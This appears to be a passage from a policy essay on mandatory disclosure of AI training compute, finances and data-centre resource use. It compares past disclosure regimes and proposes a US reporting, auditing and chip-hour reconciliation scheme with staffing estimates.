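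In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the size of a training run without giving a rival the model. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the run, on computers both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Shavit also proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards to stop states from secretly stockpiling them.

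Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes, so that if one failed, another might still catch a violation. They warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the necessary devices. These methods would let a rival government check a developer's conduct confidentially, so they offer little support for publishing the same information.

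An incident channel could be a modest start. McGuire told a panel that the dialogue might serve as a confidence-building measure, though he thought the September results were close to the most that current relations would allow. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. He added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. An exchange of compute figures would also need domestic reporting rules, and the United States revoked its federal reporting order in January 2025.

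## What the cases share, where they differ, and a reporting scheme that follows

Researchers have rarely measured how disclosure affected conflict or trust. In the table below, "not measured" means that no known study has tested the outcome.

| Case | What was disclosed, and to whom | Who checked it | Who could act on it | Sanction | Conflict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order | Training runs, clusters and security, to the Commerce Department | No published record of checks | Federal officials | No known use | Not measured | Not measured |
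| EU AI Act | Training compute and energy, to the AI Office on request | AI Office, with no published compute checks | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Not measured | Not measured |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks to the public, incidents to a state office | Nobody routinely | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Not measured | Not measured |
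| Anthropic's prospectus | Accounts and commitments, to the public | Auditors, banks, SEC staff | Investors, lenders, SEC | Lawsuits and SEC enforcement | Not measured | Not measured |
| EITI | Payments and receipts, to the public | Independent administrator | Tax authorities and civic groups, in some countries | Removal from EITI | Only a crude index, in two countries | Not measured |
| Conflict minerals rule | Origin of minerals, to the public | Seven audits for 1,017 companies in 2023 | Manufacturers, investors, customers | SEC enforcement, since relaxed | Violence rose around gold mines | Not measured |
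| Mozambique experiment | Gas plans and legal rights, to leaders or to leaders and citizens | Sponsors approved the content | Citizens | Social pressure | Violence may have fallen where citizens knew | Trust in local leaders rose very slightly |
| Peru experiment | Budgets and recall rules, to villagers | Not applicable | Voters | Recall of the mayor | Protest rose in badly run districts | Trust in the budget process fell |
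| Fracking rules | Chemicals in each well, to the public | Varied by state | Local press, environmental groups, regulators | Varied by state | Not measured, though pollution fell | Not measured |
| Texas data centre audit | Energy and water use, to the grid operator | No published record of checks | State officials | None for refusing to publish | Not measured | Not measured |
| UN military spending reports | National budgets, to the public | Nobody | Rival governments | None | No clear effect | Not measured |

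Nobody has measured how any of the AI disclosures affected conflict or trust, so forecasts of their effect on conflict depend on analogies with mines, wells and villages.

Where disclosure seems to have helped, specific people used the information and could act against those who behaved badly. Nigerian tax officials collected more tax after an audit, and critics of fracking companies could take the published records to court. Mozambican chiefs kept less of the money meant for a meeting when their neighbours, as well as the chiefs, knew about the gas. These few successes come from very different places, so they suggest how to design a rule but can't prove that the design would work.

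### Three claims about publication

Markets may well react to disclosure, but not necessarily as lawmakers wanted. Some supporters of disclosure think publication is enough because markets and the press will then push companies to change. Their best case is fracking, where water near the wells became cleaner after states made companies publish the chemicals they used, and public pressure seems to have been part of the reason. The case that least supports them is the conflict minerals rule, because companies responded by abandoning Congolese suppliers and violence rose.

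Publication can work without informed users or without a capable regulator. American factories promised to cut toxic emissions before anyone had read their figures, and no regulator was watching the Mozambican chiefs. Nigeria and Peru support the more cautious claim that publication needs both. In Peru, informing villagers led to more protest and less spending in the worst-run districts. But that claim is hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure on an incapable regulator. The EU could provide a fairer test, since the AI Office already has legal powers and expert advisers and can impose large fines. If it still can't show in a few years that it has corrected a false compute figure, formal capacity will look much less important.

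In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider claim that mandated disclosure usually fails and can't be fixed. They found several hundred disclosure requirements in the laws of California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed existing research on whether such rules work. They argue that success takes too many unlikely steps. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and readers must understand it and want to use it. Many people would rather not decide. In one study they cite, patients averaged 80 out of 100 on their wish for medical information but only 33 on their wish to make the decision themselves.

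Disclosures also compete for attention. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), an essay in The Regulatory Review, describes a mortgage form that a US agency tested carefully and made much better. Borrowers still receive at least 50 forms when they complete a purchase, and no single agency can reduce that number.

The conflict minerals reports fit this critique well, since most companies that traced their supplies couldn't tell which country the minerals came from. It fits company accounts badly, because certified accounts probably reduce fraud, as the legal scholar Eric Orts argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. Orts also counts tax returns and large banks' reports to the Federal Reserve as mandated disclosure. But those go to officials, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize only standard information that a company must give people to help them choose. Their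 critique would cover a compute label on a chatbot, but hardly a compute report that the AI Office uses to decide which duties apply.

In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb (2015) accepts that disclosure often fails to improve careful decisions. He thinks it may work better when it gives people a simple signal they can respond to intuitively, and he would test each rule instead of presuming it will fail. Testing each rule seems right, given how much the results in the table vary.

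Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that expert readers protect everyone else, because a company can give a better deal to the few people who read the terms. Comcast, for example, let customers escape an arbitration clause if they opted out within 30 days, but only those who read the contract would know that. This argument is good for consumer contracts but much weaker for shares or groundwater. If an analyst finds a hidden debt and investors sell, the price falls for every buyer. Similarly, a hydrologist who stops a data centre from draining an aquifer protects the water of neighbours who never saw the figures.

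They add that watchdogs can do their work without a mandate. Epoch AI's compute estimates partly support this. Financial commitments are harder to estimate from outside. The early count of Anthropic's commitments, based on announcements, came to far less than its prospectus later showed, although some of the deals may have been made after the count.

### Three disclosure fallacies

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about training data rules such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their datasets. It describes three fallacies that each leave a gap between a rule and its purpose.

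The specification gap appears when a rule requires the wrong information. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. She can't learn this from a summary that lists "books" as a source. She would need to search the dataset for her work, and no current policy requires developers to allow that.

The enforcement gap appears when nobody makes companies comply or checks that their answers are true. Shen and colleagues point out that nutrition labels, to which advocates often compare AI disclosure, have been poorly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency, so the state would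 probably have to rely on a consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Even accurate disclosures can fail to have the intended effect. Readers may not understand them or may have no better product to choose, and companies may comply without improving anything. After a US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting it than for omitting it.

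Shen and colleagues reason from examples and do not measure what any AI rule has achieved. Still, the specification gap clearly applies to compute and money, since a town can't plan its water supply from a national compute total.

The enforcement gap should be easier to close for compute and finances. An outsider who has only the finished model can rarely prove that a data summary is false. Computing leaves more evidence, including invoices, electricity readings and the seller's records, and auditors already know how to check finances. The main exception is a developer that trains models on its own chips, because no supplier records how many hours it uses them.

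How far the impact gap applies depends on whether readers can act on the figures. Investors can do this much more easily than residents. Shen and colleagues recommend rules with one clear purpose, a standard format on a shared website, and support for intermediaries who can analyse the data. All three recommendations suit compute and financial reports.

### Who would decide what companies report

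The scheme below is for the United States, because American developers have the largest known commitments, and it would need an act of Congress. It would cover any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or spends over $1 billion a year on developing AI. This follows Casper and colleagues' advice to set separate thresholds for compute and cost.

A group of fifteen would set the definitions and forms. Four members would come from government, including the SEC, an energy regulator and a state. Companies would have four seats, for two large developers, a smaller one and a cloud supplier. Civic groups would also have four, for residents near data centres, workers, pension savers and safety researchers. The last three seats would go to an independent accountant, an independent chip engineer and an independent security specialist. Decisions would need ten votes, so government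 and companies together couldn't pass anything without support from other members.

EITI's troubles suggest several protections against capture. Each side would choose its own members, so officials couldn't appoint friendly activists. A levy on covered companies would pay for the civic members' time and expert advice. Members would receive papers two weeks before each meeting, serve a single four-year term, and wait two years before taking a job at a covered developer. The law would set a minimum that companies must publish, which the group could add to but not reduce. The group would never see confidential reports, so company members couldn't use their seats to study competitors.

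The rules themselves would be public. In August, officials told a handful of companies that they wouldn't release a new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that hadn't been briefed might not join the reviews because they knew too little about the framework. Outsiders would also struggle to judge a review if they couldn't read its standards.

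### What each reader would see

| Figure | The public | Accredited experts | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rounded total for each model, six months after release | Total for each stage, with the method | Itemised total before release, and notice of planned runs |
| Computing capacity | Rounded company total, one year late | Totals by country and type of chip | Location and size of each large cluster |
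| Compute for automating AI research | Broad range, one year late | Quarterly share of all computing | Quarterly figures and supporting logs |
| Spending and revenue | Audited annual accounts, within four months | Costs of training and of serving customers | Underlying records on request |
| Compute commitments | Annual totals by supplier and year due, including off-balance-sheet obligations | Cancellation terms and guarantees | Full contracts |
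| Electricity and water | Site forecast before a permit vote, then monthly use | Cooling and backup power | Meter records |

The delays are longest for figures that closely matched rivals could use against each other. A six-month delay gives a developer some protection while the figure is still recent enough to compare with competing models. Site forecasts have no delay, because a town has little use for them after it has approved the project. Listed companies would keep publishing their quarterly results as securities law requires.

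*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) puts the quality of reports above their frequency, and asks the SEC to specify which AI activities and risks are material to investors. Annual accounts with common definitions would fit that advice. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend a narrow definition for incident reports at first, so that too many minor reports don't hide the important ones.

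The figure for automated research would need some explanation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information that developers should disclose about models they use internally into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A compute total covers only part of usage. It could show the regulator that automated research had doubled, but the regulator would still have to ask what the models were doing and who supervised them.

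The accredited experts would be perhaps 40 academics, financial analysts and nonprofit researchers who had passed security and conflict-of-interest checks. They would read the detailed figures in a secure room and could publish conclusions, such as "this developer's public total is consistent with its records", but not the figures.

### Who would audit, and who would edit the audit

Accounting firms would audit the financial figures. The regulator would accredit specialist auditors for the compute figures, assign them to developers and pay them from the levy, so that a company couldn't replace an auditor it found too strict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists compute accounting among the non-public information that auditors need to see, along with incident reports and internal risk assessments.

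Who controls what evaluators publish matters as much as what they can access. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

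Under the scheme, a company could ask for a redaction, but the regulator would decide. The auditor would publish a short opinion in a standard form, stating whether the figures were reliable and how many redactions the disclosure contained.

### Reconciling chip-hours

Cloud suppliers would report what they sold to each covered developer, and the regulator would compare their reports with the developer's own. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likens these suppliers to banks, which verify who their customers are and check important activities. It also warns that developers could avoid rules by splitting their work among suppliers, so the scheme would require every large supplier to report.

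The figures below are invented. They show one year's purchases by a developer, in millions of chip-hours.

| Supplier | Developer reports buying | Supplier reports selling | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 412 | 12 | Timing |
| B | 240 | 300 | 60 | Definition |
| C | 60 | 90 | 30 | Omission |
| Total | 700 | 802 | 102 | |

Supplier A invoiced 12 million chip-hours in December and delivered them in January. Under the rules, chip-hours count when they are delivered, so A moves them to the next year.

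The developer reserved 300 million chip-hours from B but reported only the 80% when its programs were running. The rules count all reserved time, so the developer adds the other 60 million. The auditor also checks B's usage logs and power records, because a developer could hide an undeclared training run in hours it describes as idle.

A subsidiary of the developer bought 30 million chip-hours from C under its own name, and the developer left them out of its report. Once it adds them, both sides report 790 million. At the chip speed and utilisation in the earlier worked example, those hours could supply about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The idle time at B caused a gap twice as large but may have been harmless, so the regulator shouldn't judge a discrepancy only by its size. It would also need to ask who placed the order with C and how the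 chips were used.

The reporting scheme must also convert chip-hours into operations. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use a hardware-based estimate like the EU's, and propose that cloud suppliers check the result against the hours they billed and report twice a year. Even honest reports may disagree on the number of operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run that an operator counts as 10^25 operations, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeated calculations to save memory. The reporting form would need fields for both numbers.

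Chips that a developer owns need a different check. A developer with 50,000 chips can use at most 438 million chip-hours in a year. If it reports using 350 million, the remaining 88 million could supply about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model above California's threshold. An auditor would compare the reported use with maintenance records and the electricity meter, although electricity use doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

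The comparison is also weaker when buyer and seller have reasons to agree on a false number. Google sells computing to other companies but also trains its own models, and Amazon both supplies Anthropic and invests in it. In these cases, the auditor would need evidence from a third party, such as the chip maker or the electric utility.

### Staff and powers

The Commerce Department once expected at most fifteen companies to exceed its reporting thresholds. Suppose the scheme covers fifteen developers and ten cloud suppliers. If four auditors spend ten weeks on each developer and three spend six weeks on each supplier, the work takes 780 person-weeks a year. That requires about 18 auditors, each working 44 weeks a year.

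The regulator might need another 32 people: eight to reconcile data, six chip engineers, five accountants, six lawyers and investigators, four security specialists and three to support the multi-stakeholder group. Including the auditors, the total would be 50. At $400,000 each, including equipment and overheads, they would cost $20 million a year, or $1.3 million per developer. These are rough assumptions, and the energy agencies would need more staff for the site reports. But even twice the cost would be small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in one quarter.

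Hiring staff would be harder than funding them, because AI companies compete for the same engineers. Existing agencies have little spare capacity. Avellar and Grunewald say a small budget and outdated technology hold back the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the 2024 survey. They doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for it would fully solve the problem. They favour accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet for export controls.

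The regulator would need the power to demand records from developers, subsidiaries and suppliers, interview employees, enter data centres and order corrections. Its inspectors should test equipment as well as count it. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers.

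Fines for false reports could reach 1% of annual revenue, enough to matter to a large company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a stronger incentive, making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in regulation. Losing that access could ruin a developer, so a regulator would probably reserve this penalty for a developer that refused to report at all. The scheme would also give whistleblower protection to employees who schedule or pay for computing, which California's special rules may not do.

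Within 90 days of finding an unexplained gap of more than 1%, the regulator would also have to say publicly what it was doing about it, without revealing confidential figures. This would make it harder for officials to ignore the reports.

### Objections to the scheme

Cost is a serious objection to requiring disclosure from small companies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that collecting information costs small and large firms about the same, so disclosure can protect established companies from competition. The thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reports would take each covered company about 330 hours a year. Even twenty times that much work would occupy fewer than four full-time employees, though the burden would be heavier for a young laboratory that has just passed the threshold than for Google.

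Trade secrets are harder to protect. Rounding and delay reduce what rivals can learn, but published commitments would still show roughly how fast a developer planned to grow. Applying the rules to private companies as well as listed ones would stop OpenAI from reading Anthropic's accounts while keeping its own private. Chinese competitors might still publish nothing, which would put American developers at some disadvantage. If the disadvantage proved serious, the regulator could lengthen the delay for capacity and commitments without making the other figures less useful.

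A database of cluster locations and training plans would be an obvious target for spies. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that deeper access for auditors could expose valuable or sensitive assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. The regulator could reduce the risk, though not eliminate it, by storing the locations offline, letting auditors work only on company premises, and not collecting model weights, which it wouldn't need to count chip-hours.

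Officials could also misuse the system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that some tools for verifying how people use chips could enable far-reaching monitoring and control. Periodic totals for large developers are much less intrusive than live monitoring of every chip. The law should also bar officials from using the reports for unrelated purposes.

The greatest danger is probably ritual compliance, in which companies file the forms, auditors sign them and nothing changes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers who pass a disclosure rule may consider the problem solved and never attempt anything more effective. Tying the disclosed figures to decisions would help. For example, a council would use the site forecast to set a permit limit, and the regulator would use compute totals to decide which safety duties apply.

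After three years, the regulator would publish a list of who had used each figure and for what decision, and stop requiring figures that had served no purpose. It would have to consider changes in companies' conduct as well as the number of readers, since publishing a figure may have made a developer more careful even if few people read it.
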